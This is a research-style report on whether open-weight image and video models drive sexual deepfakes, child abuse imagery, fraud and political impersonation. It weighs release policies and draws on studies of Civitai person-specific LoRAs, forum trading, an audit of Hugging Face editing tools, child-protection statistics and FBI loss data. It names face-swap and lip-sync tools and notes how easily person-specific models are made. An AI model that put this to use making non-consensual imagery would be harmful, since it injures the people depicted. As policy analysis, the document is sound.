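The answer also depends on the baseline. If every developer compares a new model only with the best one already available, each release may seem to add little, even though the releases since 2022 have together added a great deal. Kapoor and colleagues allow for other baselines, including a restricted release of the same model. They also say their framework cannot determine whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the benefits against the risks or account for the downsides of keeping a model closed.

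### The case for safeguards and stages

Kamachee and colleagues focus on what developers should do before they publish weights, and do not want to prohibit powerful open models. They think such models spread power more widely and make open safety research possible. They deny that such models are necessarily harmful on balance, and think more of them are probably inevitable. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a member of the group, also co-wrote the paper on marginal risk.

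They argue from the precedent of Stable Diffusion. After 2022, developers could see that people would use capable, poorly safeguarded open models to make fake nudes, so the same abuse of video models was foreseeable. A few model families accounted for most of the sexual video models and clips in the online communities that the researchers searched, although these counts covered all sexual content, not only images of real people. If the abuse is that concentrated, the decisions of a few companies can make a large difference.

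Those companies also have ways to make misuse harder. They can remove sexual material from the training data, train a finished model to lose unwanted abilities, and test how easily others can restore those abilities. They can also offer the model through their own service first and fix the problems that appear before releasing it openly. Because such measures exist, Kamachee and colleagues consider some of the harm avoidable. They also ask model-sharing sites to look for and remove models designed for non-consensual imagery.

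The main argument for staged release is that developers cannot take weights back once they are public. A company that finds a problem while it still runs the model can change the model for everyone, but after an open release it can only publish a safer version and hope that people switch.

Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that staged release burdens academics and small developers more than large companies. They also acknowledge that safeguards against sexual imagery affect adults who agree to appear in it, and that some countries are likely to protect even consensual "nudification" as free expression.

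### The argument that it is too late

Kamachee and colleagues reject the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, which a developer might use to call these precautions pointless because abusers can keep using less careful companies' models. They do accept that determined users can get round any safeguard.

Their main reply is that many abusers are not determined. A substantial fraction are teenagers, often with little technical skill, who may give up if a tool is hard to find or use. They compare this with online piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%. The comparison is imperfect because a boy who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no legitimate version to turn to, as a film pirate does. Pirates also have to search again for each new film, while a downloaded model keeps working, so the comparison fits people who use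 apps better than people who run models themselves.

The group also argues that early releases shape what comes later. LAION published its image collection in March 2022, a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it in December 2023, and LAION released a cleaned version in August 2024. By then developers had trained Stable Diffusion and other widely used systems on the original. This is good evidence for taking care before a release, because repairs made afterwards may change little.

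Safeguards also help keep abuse from seeming normal, and lawmakers can write rules against deliberately removing them. Kamachee and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom if every developer cites the others' carelessness to justify its own.

The argument that it is too late is also limited to abilities that people already have. Someone with a copy of an old image generator would need to do a great deal of further work to turn it into a good video generator. The argument is therefore more plausible for another model of similar quality than for a clear advance, such as the first open model to imitate a face and voice together.

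### The case for withholding and bans

Victims' advocates start with the wrong done to the person depicted. *Protect women from AI nudifier apps*, a campaign page by the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, says: "That is sexual abuse. And tech companies make money from it." The page cites research that found sexualized deepfakes of 147 European politicians, 138 of them women.

The argument is roughly that making a sexual image of someone without her consent is abuse, even if nobody mistakes it for a real photograph. A tool made mainly for that purpose therefore has little legitimate use to protect. People who supply it or profit from it share responsibility for the abuse, and stopping the supply is fairer than leaving each victim to chase copies of the image.

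Jenna Sherman, campaign director of the women's rights group UltraViolet, applies this reasoning to app stores in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (2026). She cites an investigation that put Apple and Google's combined revenue from such apps at $3.9 billion. The figure appears to include Grok, a general chatbot, so it is a poor measure of what people paid for fake nudes. She also cites a network of more than 400 apps that people could use to make sexual deepfakes, including of children.

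Child-protection bodies emphasize how little an abuser now needs to make sexual images of children. In comments that NTIA quotes, Thorn describes abusers who turn innocent pictures of children into sexual ones for extortion, and children who use such images to bully others. Yet Thorn also recommends filtering training data, which is a safeguard rather than a ban. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, directed its objections at hosts, criticizing GitHub in 2023 for hosting DeepFaceLab, whose pages linked directly to a leading website for sexual deepfakes.

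This view centers on consent and who must prove it. The researcher Silvia Semenzin argues in Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* that whoever makes or shares an image should have to show that the person depicted agreed. Otherwise, a victim has to prove that she never authorized an image that is already circulating.

Some governments have moved in this direction. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has prohibited supplying or using an AI system that generates realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A supporter quoted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* justified the ban by appealing to fundamental rights and human dignity. In comments to the Council of the EU, Ireland supported a prohibition, while Finland opposed adding new prohibitions to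 that particular law because they could delay it.

The EU's ban still allows companies to offer a system if it has adequate technical safeguards against making such material, according to Kitson (2026) in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. For general image generators, the law therefore comes close to what Kamachee and colleagues propose. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, writes that the AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not apply here, but that it is uncertain whether the ban covers someone who only distributes weights.

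That uncertainty matters because an app is only one way to reach a model. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a test by the European non-profit AI Forensics. Its researchers gave the nine most popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face a picture of a woman and a plain six-word request to make her topless, and seven complied. Only 3% of the tools the group audited had any moderation. These tools run on Hugging Face's own cloud service, so the company could block requests there without recalling any weights.

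The test also exposes the hardest problem for a ban based on a tool's main use. An image editor that will undress a woman may be used mostly to remove strangers from holiday photographs. Inspecting a face adapter also cannot reveal whether the people its users depict have consented. A LoRA made to generate nudes of a particular person is much easier to judge, and Kapoor and colleagues, Kamachee and colleagues and the campaigners largely agree about such models.

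### Where the views part

For general tools, the most basic factual dispute is over how much abuse depends on open models. If investigators traced a representative sample of fake nudes and found that most came from closed services, the case for restricting weights would be much weaker. Open release would be harder to defend if most came from recently released open models and the number of victims rose after each release.

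People also disagree about what abusers do when they lose a tool. If the number of victims fell and stayed lower after a site or government imposed restrictions, that would be strong evidence against the claim that it is too late for restrictions to work. A fall in the number of models on one site would not be enough, since users could have gone elsewhere. If the number of victims stayed the same, campaigners would have reason to put more effort into removing images and prosecuting the people who make them.

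The case for safeguards depends especially on how long they last. If hobbyists could cheaply undo every safeguard within days of a release, some supporters might accept unrestricted release, while others would want developers to withhold capable models altogether. Evidence that safeguards kept working for most users would make it harder for developers to defend releasing models without them.

People also disagree about how useful open weights are to researchers. If scientists could do nearly all of their work through supervised access, one of the main reasons for publishing a face generator's weights would disappear. If work on detecting fakes proved impossible without those weights, campaigners would have to consider that withholding them would harm victims.

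Other disagreements are moral, such as how far developers are responsible for what strangers foreseeably do with their work, and whether benefits to many users can justify serious harm to a smaller number of people who never agreed to bear it. A person who thinks that supplying a nudification tool makes someone complicit in abuse will not excuse the supplier because a hundred similar tools exist. Evidence about marginal risk could change which tools she tries to stop first, but she would still consider the supplier complicit.

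The camps also differ on who should bear the burden of proof while the facts are uncertain. Supporters of openness want evidence of added harm before anyone restricts a useful model. Their critics want developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it, because nobody can recall the weights afterward.

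## How much sexual imagery of real people traces to open models?

Nobody has taken a representative sample of fake sexual pictures of real people and worked out which software made them. Researchers have instead counted add-ons on a model-sharing site, paid requests, forum posts, and images that reach child-protection bodies. All of these counts miss pictures that people make and keep on their own computers.

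### Add-ons made to depict one person

The largest count comes from Hawkins and colleagues at Oxford, who collected the public records of every Civitai model tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024. They found 34,439 models, which users had downloaded 14,908,183 times since the site opened in November 2022. Uploaders had tagged 80% of the models as LoRAs. Nearly all were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of a real person, and most had that person's name in the title.

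"Celebrity" was a loose label. Uploaders had also tagged 1,165 of these models with Instagram, 504 with YouTube, 317 with Twitch and 287 with TikTok, and at least one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The 100 most downloaded models depicted more conventional celebrities: 46 were of people from film and television, 25 of musicians, 14 of performers in pornography and 13 of internet personalities. Ninety-seven depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted groups. These 100 models accounted for about 1.43 million downloads, just under a tenth of the total, so most downloads were of the thousands of less popular models.

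A few uploaders provided much of the supply. The models came from 2,804 accounts, about half of which had uploaded only one, but a single account had uploaded 975. Money doesn't seem to have been the main motive, at least on the site itself, where tips for all these models totaled roughly $1,500.

Hawkins and colleagues read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face. They left out rarely used variants, such as those with fewer than 250 downloads on Civitai. About 2,080 of the variants were designed to depict a particular person, and 96% of those depicted women, judging by the names. Civitai hosted about nine in ten of these person-specific variants. On that site, they made up 11% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 35% of the Flux variants.

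It is much harder to tell how many of these models were meant for sexual pictures. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", 0.2% had "nude" and 0.1% had "nsfw" (not safe for work). In the hand-labelled group, 257 models, or about 12%, also counted as sexual, mostly because they depicted performers in pornography.

Uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit words. Civitai's rules at the time prohibited sexual pictures of real people but did not clearly prohibit models that could make them, so a model with innocent example pictures could stay up. Some descriptions still hinted at sexual use, such as one that mentioned a higher chance of revealing clothing. The rarity of explicit tags is therefore weak evidence that people rarely used the models for sexual pictures. But the word "sexy" is also weak evidence of intent to make nudes, since an uploader might use it for an ordinary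 glamour portrait. Hawkins and colleagues did not generate pictures with the models, for ethical reasons, so they could not check what the models produced.

Downloads are also a poor measure of how many images people made, because someone who downloads a LoRA may never use it or may make thousands of images with it. The study could not count LoRAs that people trained at home or exchanged privately.

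The finding that a LoRA can be made from 20 pictures in 15 minutes comes from model descriptions, online guides and a video tutorial, not from an experiment. Some of the most popular models were trained on around 200 pictures, and the tutorial's instructions were for a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which most home computers lack. Still, making a LoRA is easy for anyone who owns a powerful gaming computer or rents one online.

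The study shows that open weights support a large public supply of tools for depicting particular women. These tools need a downloadable base model, so they could not have spread this way if developers had offered every base model only through their own websites.

### Paying for a likeness

Requests show more directly what people want. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) studies a Civitai feature that lets users offer the site's virtual currency for a model, picture or video, which other users compete to supply. The researchers collected 4,847 public requests posted between October 2023 and January 2025. A language model sorted them by theme, and a human annotator checked every request it had identified as seeking a real person's likeness.

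They confirmed 323 such requests, or 6.7% of the total. Of these, 289 targeted women, 31 targeted men and one targeted a non-binary person. The other two involved several people or nobody specific. Actors and actresses were by far the largest group. Only 24 of the 323 requests were explicit, and 23 of those targeted women.

About 2,300 requests on the marketplace, or 48%, were for explicit content. Only about 1% of these were for an identified real person, so much of the sexual activity on a model-sharing site may involve invented people.

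The figure of 24 is probably too low. The language model would not process very explicit images, so the study gave it only the titles and descriptions of requests that Civitai had rated explicit. It would have missed any of those requests that identified a woman only through her photographs. The study also could not track the later use of LoRAs, which made up 62% of all requests. Someone could commission a LoRA of an actress with innocent example pictures and then use it to make nudes.

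Civitai displayed a notice on some requests for a real person's likeness. The notice allowed only non-sexual images and non-commercial use, and it offered the person depicted a way to have the request removed. It appeared on 85.6% of the non-explicit requests for real people but only 58.3% (14 of 24) of the explicit ones. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were so few explicit requests, but ten of them had no notice even though the site's rules prohibited such content.

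Buyers paid an average of $6 for explicit requests, though some arranged further payments in the comments. Claims of consent mostly had to be taken on trust. In one case, other users questioned the ethics of a request, and the buyer replied that the woman in the example pictures was his wife. The other users could not check this, and the woman could not confirm or deny that she had agreed.

### What two forums share

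*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 comments from a recurring 4chan discussion about fake sexual imagery and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities devoted to sexual AI content. Both collections covered the same 165 days, from June to November 2025. The researchers worked only with text and never viewed the images.

The researchers labelled 400 4chan posts by hand, then used software to label the rest. About 111,000 comments appeared to share generated content. LoRAs came up in 13,834 comments, more than any other kind of tool or resource. Guides that participants repeatedly posted led to 156 LoRAs of 141 female celebrities, and the researchers found none of men. Three quarters of the requests for resources were for the means to generate pictures independently.

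The researchers found 17,702 comments asking others to make a picture, and only 62 of them, about 0.4%, received a reply with an image or a resource. The true response rate could be higher, because the software that classified each comment's purpose was fairly unreliable, scoring 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it mostly erred by missing things. But the rate would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion that makers on the forum post what they like and mostly ignore requests.

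That gives disappointed requesters a reason to learn how to make the images themselves. Among users who posted under a name, 172 shared generated content, and 71 of those had started out in another role. Before posting their first picture, 40 of the 71 had interacted with someone who taught or shared tools. Medeiros and colleagues consider these teachers a promising target for intervention. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the researchers did not report how often users who never made pictures had similar contact. In addition, more than 95% of posts were anonymous, so the named users may be unusual.

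Celebrities were the main targets. The software identified 6,098 comments requesting celebrities and 190 requesting people the poster knew. But one commenter said they had made LoRAs of every girl they knew by following a guide meant for celebrity LoRAs.

On Reddit, by contrast, the researchers found links to 54 commercial "nudification" apps, which run on the companies' own computers. These apps appeared in 3,683 submissions, or 4.7% of the total, and only one of those submissions contained the word "consent". Two thirds of the users who mentioned an app also posted a referral link, which could earn them free credits.

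Part of this contrast comes from the research method. On Reddit, Medeiros and colleagues searched only for the names of commercial apps, because the communities discussed too many other subjects for the software they had used on 4chan to work. That search would have missed LoRA trading even if it was common. They did check for one downloadable model for making nudes, the one 4chan users mentioned most. They found 1,049 mentions on 4chan and 18 on Reddit, which supports the idea that the two forums' users differ in skill.

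### What the child-protection figures count

The statistics most often quoted in this debate concern children. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), in Britain, finds child sexual abuse material online and works to get it removed. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), in the United States, runs the CyberTipline, which receives reports from the public and online companies. The two organizations' numbers differ enormously because the organizations count different things.

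| Body | What it counts | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Real children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWF | Realistic AI-generated still images that analysts judged illegal | 4,586 | 6,310 | Some, share unknown |
| IWF | Realistic AI-generated videos that analysts judged illegal | 3,440 | No figure | Often, share unknown |
| IWF and Childline | Reports from under-18s who believed that sexual imagery of them was faked | 397 | 420 | All |
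| NCMEC | CyberTipline reports with any link to generative AI | More than 400,000 | No figure | Some, share unknown |

The IWF's image figures count pictures, not children. Its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* warns that one child may appear many times and some creators make large sets of images of the same child. AI-generated images were 1% of the child sexual abuse images the IWF recorded in 2025, and 97% of the AI-generated images depicted girls.

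Analysts found 6,310 AI-generated child sexual abuse images in the first half of 2026, the latest period reported. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%, 2026 Half-Year Figures Top Entire* (Pandey, 2026) compares this with 4,512 for all of 2025, a total slightly lower than the one in IWF's annual data. With either 2025 total, the monthly rate in 2026 was well over twice the previous year's. The 2026 count covers only still images, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році вже* (2026).

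The apparent trend depends on the starting year. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) gives a total of 8,029 images and videos for 2025, 14% more than in 2024. It reports that videos rose by 26,362% to 3,440, which implies that there were only 13 in 2024. These figures suggest that analysts found about 7,000 still images in 2024, and that the number fell by roughly a third in 2025 before rising sharply. The counts also depend on where analysts look and what people report to them, so they do not track production exactly.

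IWF does not say what share of the images depict real, recognizable children. Its analysts often see new images of well-known abuse victims, and they found subscription services offering AI models of children, some clearly based on known victims. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels of* (2026) describes the videos as "often including real and recognisable child victims." Images of invented children may also depend on real abuse, because offenders often train models on photographs of it.

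The helpline figures are much smaller but clearer on this point, since every report comes from a real child. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves say* (2026) counts reports in which the child believes the picture is fake. They come through Report Remove, a British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down. In the first half of 2026, analysts confirmed that 268 of 420 reports contained illegal material, compared with 221 of 397 in all of 2025. The count relies on the child's judgment and includes ordinary photo editing as well as AI. Children have only been able to flag a picture as fake since 2025, so greater awareness of the option may explain some of the increase.

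CyberTipline reports need the most care. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives totals of 4,700 for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and more than 400,000 for 2025. An earlier version of the page put the 2025 total at 1.5 million, but NCMEC explained there that 1.1 million of those reports came from Amazon's AI services and contained no information that anyone could act on. Even the lower total covers several quite different things:

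- more than 145,000 reports of people using AI to engage with or alter an existing abuse file, with no text prompt included
- more than 30,000 reports of attempts to generate abuse imagery by uploading a file and writing a prompt
- more than 12,000 reports of abuse material that companies found in training data
- more than 7,000 reports of people generating or possessing AI-made abuse material
- more than 3,000 reports of other uses, such as exploitative chats
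- more than 200,000 reports with some link to AI but too little information to show what it was

An uploaded or altered file may well show a real child, but NCMEC does not say how often it does. The 400,000 reports are therefore not a count of fake images or of victims. They are about 2% of the 21.3 million reports of all kinds that NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gives for that year.

NCMEC's most direct figure for real children is the more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated abuse material whom investigators identified in 2024 and 2025. This is a minimum, since many victims are never identified. In many of the identified cases, the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them.

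### Effects on the people depicted

In a statement published by the IWF, Rani Govender of the NSPCC, the British children's charity that runs Childline, says that children who contact its counsellors about fake sexual images are often "frightened, ashamed, and unsure where to turn." NCMEC reports harassment, bullying and psychological harm, with devastating consequences for some families.

Blackmail is also common in these accounts. NCMEC has seen cases in which, after a child refused to send a nude picture, the offender made a fake one and threatened to use it unless the child sent real ones. The usual advice never to send such pictures would not have protected these children. New fakes also victimize again people whose abuse was photographed in the past, even though that abuse may have ended years ago.

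Schools are a frequent setting for sexual deepfakes. Medeiros and colleagues cite reports since 2023 of pupils at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries using "nudify" tools on classmates, with at least 600 identified victims in total and more than 60 alleged victims in a single North American case. In surveys that Hawkins and colleagues cite, 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school, and 13% of British teenagers had experienced a sexually explicit deepfake. A teenager who had only seen or heard about a fake of someone else would count in these surveys, so the figures do not show that one teenager in eight has been a victim.

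This evidence describes the kinds of harm better than their frequency or duration. Counsellors hear from people who seek help, who may be more distressed than other victims or better informed about where to find help. Evidence about children also cannot show how a fake affects an actress, a teacher or a woman whose former partner made it. Repeated interviews with a broad group of victims would better show how long the distress lasts and whether removing the pictures relieves it.

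LoRAs may make recovery harder because, as Ghosh and colleagues point out, the files can persist and circulate long after the original request. Even if a woman gets every existing fake removed, anyone who kept the file could make new ones.

### Open models and commercial apps

For celebrities, the evidence that open models contribute to the problem is strong. Thousands of public LoRAs depict famous women, and members of a forum devoted to fake sexual imagery share similar files and mostly prefer them to commercial apps. But people also use closed systems. Among the 4chan comments that mentioned a model, Medeiros and colleagues found 1,295 references to xAI's Grok and 1,167 to Stable Diffusion. Many of the other references were to customized models, so the counts don't establish that closed systems were more common, only that people used them too.

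Commercial apps are probably more important than LoRAs when the victims are classmates or colleagues, since the apps are easier to use and the school cases involve "nudify" tools. But neither the school reports nor the forum study measures what share of private victims were targeted with each method.

The comparison is also less clear because some commercial apps may run on modified open models. Medeiros and colleagues identified the 54 apps by their names and links, which do not show which model each app uses. If most of them use open models, open release also contributes to the abuse of private people, even though the abusers never download any weights. Restricting open releases would do less for those victims if most of the apps use models that their operators built or licensed privately.

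Each source also covers some tools better than others. Civitai's records cover open models because those are what the site hosts. Online companies can report to the CyberTipline what happens on their own services, but they cannot see a picture that someone makes at home until that person uploads it. A rise in CyberTipline reports could therefore reflect more abuse on closed services, better detection or a new reporting policy, even if the use of open models has not changed.

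To answer this question, investigators would need to start with victims instead of tools. They could take a random sample of cases from helplines, police and removal services, and trace each picture to the app or model that made it. Seized computers would sometimes contain the model and the original photographs. For apps, investigators would need the operators' server records to identify the base model. Counting the people depicted as well as the pictures would prevent one prolific offender from dominating the results. Separating celebrities, private adults and children would show whether the share traced to open models differs among these groups.

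Existing records are not good enough to show how much of this imagery traces to open models. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000 AI-generated images and videos in CyberTipline reports. The companies that submitted the reports had labelled just over 11,000 as AI-generated, although the form had offered a way to do so since October 2023. A company that does not label an image as AI-generated is unlikely to report which model made it.

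## How much fraud and political impersonation traces to open models?

No collection of models for fraud or political impersonation compares to the thousands of "Celebrity" models that Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai. Someone making a fake video of a prime minister recommending an investment has no reason to upload a model with his name on it, and may not need a model of him at all, because there are hours of real footage to alter. The evidence therefore comes from individual cases and from loss figures that cover AI in general rather than open models specifically. Journalists and researchers can usually establish whose face a fake copied and what it was for, but seldom which software made it.

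### Real footage with new mouths

The best-documented recent case is a network of at least 293 accounts that use real influencers' faces to spread divisive political claims, mostly about Canada's trade war with the United States. Steel and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Stolen Faces*, a report from Canada's Media Ecosystem Observatory. They found 257 of the accounts on TikTok and 36 on Instagram by following shared formats, titles, captions and typing errors from one account to the next. Between 7 August and 4 November 2026, the accounts posted 3,201 videos, which received 22.1 million plays. Over that period, the number of active accounts grew from three to 157, and their combined output rose from two videos a day to 108.

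Steel and colleagues also compared some of the videos with their originals. In June the American creator Ashley Hetherington posted a TikTok about dating as a Christian woman. In October an Instagram account called Raven appeared to show her talking about tariffs and Alberta's referendum. The operators had looped the first 21 seconds of her video forwards and backwards for 200 seconds. When the researchers aligned the copy with the original, the median pixel correlation (1 means identical) was 0.90 for her hair and 0.84 for her eyes, but only 0.61 for her mouth. The operators had kept most of the picture, redrawn her lips and added an AI voice.

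Another account made six videos from one clip of the creator Andrei Jikh. In one, he appears to say that Canada's economy is collapsing, and in another, he appears to say that it is building a future beyond the United States.

This technique is much easier for software than placing a person in a new scene, because the likeness comes from the real footage and the program only has to generate a mouth that fits the new words. Removing InstantID or every LoRA of an influencer from the internet would not have prevented it. Researchers released an open lip-sync program, Wav2Lip, in 2020, and commercial services such as HeyGen can also match a mouth to new speech. The pixel comparison shows that someone redrew the mouth, but not whether they used an open program or a commercial one.

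Steel and colleagues conclude that the network is almost certainly run from outside North America. Activity dropped during the night in East and Southeast Asia, and some accounts had Chinese-language settings or a registration in China. The researchers don't know the network's purpose, and they found no visible way for it to make money.

Its effect on politics is also uncertain, because one person can play a video several times and viewers may not believe what they see. Nearly a quarter of the plays, 5.1 million, went to one invented story about a 48-hour ultimatum from Donald Trump. The harm to the people copied is easier to establish. Serapio (2026), in *AI deepfakes use Canadian influencers’ faces to spread political disinformation*, interviewed Cole Bennett, a 29-year-old political commentator whose followers sent him videos of himself. "The words coming out of my mouth weren't my words,"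 he said. Someone had put an AI voice over his footage while he was posting about the Alberta referendum, so the fakes may well have reached people looking for his real opinion.

TikTok's AI label appeared on only 4% of the videos built on real creators' footage, and the network did not disclose its use of AI in any of its videos. All the accounts were still active on 11 November. Two days later TikTok said it had taken down accounts associated with the network, according to CTV News' *TikTok says it has taken down deepfake videos spreading trade falsehoods* (2026).

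Earlier political networks often needed even less technology. In 2024, CNN and the Centre for Information Resilience found more than 16 coordinated X accounts that used stolen photographs of European influencers to promote Trump, according to OECD's *Deepfake Influencer Photos Fuel Pro-Trump Misinformation Campaign on X* (2024). *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) cites large audits that found AI-generated profile pictures, which show no real person, on many inauthentic Twitter accounts. A false persona does not require a likeness-preserving generator, so a count of fake political accounts would greatly overstate the role of these generators.

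### Faces that sell things

In the summer of 2025, Judy Skene, then in her mid-eighties and living in Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, saw a Facebook advertisement in which Prime Minister Mark Carney appeared to promote a cryptocurrency platform. She understood him to say that the Bank of Canada would back a $350 investment. Foran (2026) reports in *Ontario senior bilked out of $900K after falling victim to crypto scam* that after she paid, a caller told her that her money had already tripled. Over the next few months she invested everything she had, including $300,000 from a mortgage on her flat, while a fake account showed her savings almost doubling. She lost $900,000 and at one point felt like taking her own life.

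The fake Carney video persuaded her to make a small first payment, and the phone calls and fake account persuaded her to pay the rest. Similar schemes often begin with a text message or a dating app, so the whole loss shouldn't be attributed to the video, but she might never have signed up if a stranger had made the same offer. She remembered an advertisement, some calls and a balance on a screen, none of which would help an investigator identify the software used to make the video.

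Advertisers have used influencers' faces in a similar way. SmarterArticles' *Deepfakes Did Not Steal Your Face* (2026) retells a *Guardian* report of 12 September 2026 by Arielle Pardes about Emily Schuman, a lifestyle blogger with more than 500,000 Instagram followers. An advertisement for Gala, a telehealth company Schuman had never heard of, used a selfie she had taken in her car and posted years earlier, and showed her holding up a vial of weight-loss medication. Another advertisement showed her with darker hair, applying foundation from a brand called Meroda, and pictures on TikTok showed her promoting Superpower, a blood-testing company. Her followers noticed before she did. She and her manager spent weeks pressing Meta to take down the first advertisement, and the one for foundation was still circulating when Pardes wrote.

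The name in an advertisement doesn't establish who made the picture, because marketers paid by commission often write their own advertisements. Schuman's reported losses are time and some of her followers' trust, not money.

Her case is much closer than the Canadian network to what likeness-preserving generators do, since the pictures gave her new hair, objects and actions. InstantID could produce a new portrait from one selfie, but so could several closed image editors. In July 2026, Meta offered a feature that would have made copying her face even easier. According to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *Ex-Muse Me?* (2026), the company's Muse Image generator let anyone who knew the username of a person's public Instagram account make pictures with that person's face. The feature was on by default and did not notify them. Meta removed it three days after launch.

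Sometimes it is disputed whether an AI image copies a real person at all. A model called Mel said in February 2026 that a fashion brand's AI advertisement had reproduced her face and outfit from photographs taken in 2023. The Daily Dot's *This is insane* describes the matches she pointed out, including her freckles and a bump on her nose. The resemblance alone can't establish whether someone supplied her photographs as reference images, the generator learned her face in training, or the match is a coincidence, though so many shared details make coincidence less likely.

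Other accounts use celebrities to make an invented person look real. The news outlet Indicator found AI-generated influencers on Instagram who appeared in synthetic pictures beside celebrities including Sydney Sweeney, Cristiano Ronaldo and Mike Tyson. The pictures attracted followers, whom the operators then encouraged to pay for synthetic nudes of the influencer. Indicator later found ten more such accounts with nearly three million followers in total. These accounts misuse the celebrities' faces and deceive the people who pay. Both open models such as WithAnyone and closed services could make multi-person pictures of this kind.

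The tools that journalists name in this trade are mostly closed. Briefly's *How Fake AI Influencers Generate Real Cash* lists Sora, Nano Banana and Kling as platforms people use to generate fake influencers, and mentions paid courses on making them look realistic. These are examples rather than a count, and inventing an influencer doesn't impersonate a real person. But they show that people who want to make money from synthetic faces are willing to use commercial services.

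### What the loss figures count

The most detailed official figures come from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online crime for the FBI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) was the first to track AI separately, using a label that staff can attach to any type of crime, so the last row of this table overlaps with the others.

| IC3 category, 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses |
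|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | $20.88 billion |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $0.80 billion |
| AI-related | 22,364 | $0.89 billion |

AI-related complaints made up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of the losses. Their average loss was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Most of the AI-related losses came from investment fraud, where victims lose large sums anyway, so the higher average doesn't show that AI makes fraud more lucrative. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports $632 million in AI-related investment losses, which is 7% of all investment losses and 71% of all AI-related losses.

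None of these totals counts synthetic faces separately. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* explains that the "AI-driven" label covers complaints that "contained references to" AI. Such a complaint could refer to a fake video, a cloned voice, a message written by a chatbot or an AI trading system that never existed. The $893 million may therefore be much too high for synthetic faces alone.

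The figure may also be too low, because a victim who never realizes a video is fake has no reason to mention AI. The FBI acknowledges that the AI figures could be understated, and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls them "a floor, not a ceiling." That is reasonable for losses from all uses of AI, but it doesn't show that fake faces alone account for at least $893 million.

The table also shows how much impersonation takes place without imitating anyone's face. In business email compromise, a criminal typically poses as a colleague or a company in an email and redirects a payment. This type of crime cost victims more than three times as much as everything labelled AI-related. In March 2025, an older person in Missouri who was buying a property received an email that seemed to come from the title company, with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million. Complaints about people posing as government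 officials rose from 17,367 in 2024 to 32,424 in 2025, and the losses nearly doubled. These figures do not show whether deepfakes caused the increase, because the category records whom the criminal impersonated and not whether they used a video, a phone call or a text message.

Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) gives still broader totals, with a record $15.9 billion in reported scam losses and estimates of more than $500 billion a year. Any count based on reports may therefore miss a large share of losses. The FBI's 2025 figures came out in April 2026, so comparable figures for 2026 are unlikely before the spring of 2027.

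### Live face swapping

A forger preparing a video in advance can generate it several times, choose the best version and cut out the mistakes, but a live swap has to work on every frame as the camera records it. The software finds the caller's face, replaces it with the target's, blends the edges and passes the result to the video-call program as if it came from an ordinary webcam. At 25 frames a second, it has 40 milliseconds for each frame, so live swapping has mostly relied on small, specialized networks rather than the large diffusion models that make new scenes from a description.

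In a faked live video call, the caller's own head and body supply the movement, so the caller can answer questions and react to the victim. The voice is also the caller's unless a second program converts it. A faked voice call needs no face, and a fake talking advertisement needs both a face and a voice but not in real time. A restriction on one of these tools may have no effect on the others.

Open programs for swapping faces in live video include DeepFaceLive and Deep-Live-Cam. DeepFaceLive comes from the developer of DeepFaceLab, whose presence on GitHub campaigners criticized in 2023. Deep-Live-Cam can work from a single photograph. Fraudsters could use these tools, but their availability doesn't show how many do.

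Even the most famous case of a fake video call may not have involved a live swap. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video conference with people who looked like its finance chief and other colleagues. The Hong Kong police believed the criminals had downloaded real videos beforehand and used AI to add voices. If so, the call was closer to the doctored clips of Hetherington and Jikh than to a live conversation, and it provides little evidence of how well live swapping works.

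### Tracing a fake to its tool

A LoRA may have an actress's name on it, but nothing in a lip-sync program or an identity adapter shows whose face people use it on. Its download records also don't show whether the user is a fraudster or a film studio that wants to dub an actor.

One fake can also come from several tools. A forger might take real footage of a politician, clone the voice with a paid service, redraw the mouth with an open program and have a chatbot write the script. Whether that fake came from an open model depends on the step, so it is more useful to ask which step the forger could not have done as cheaply another way.

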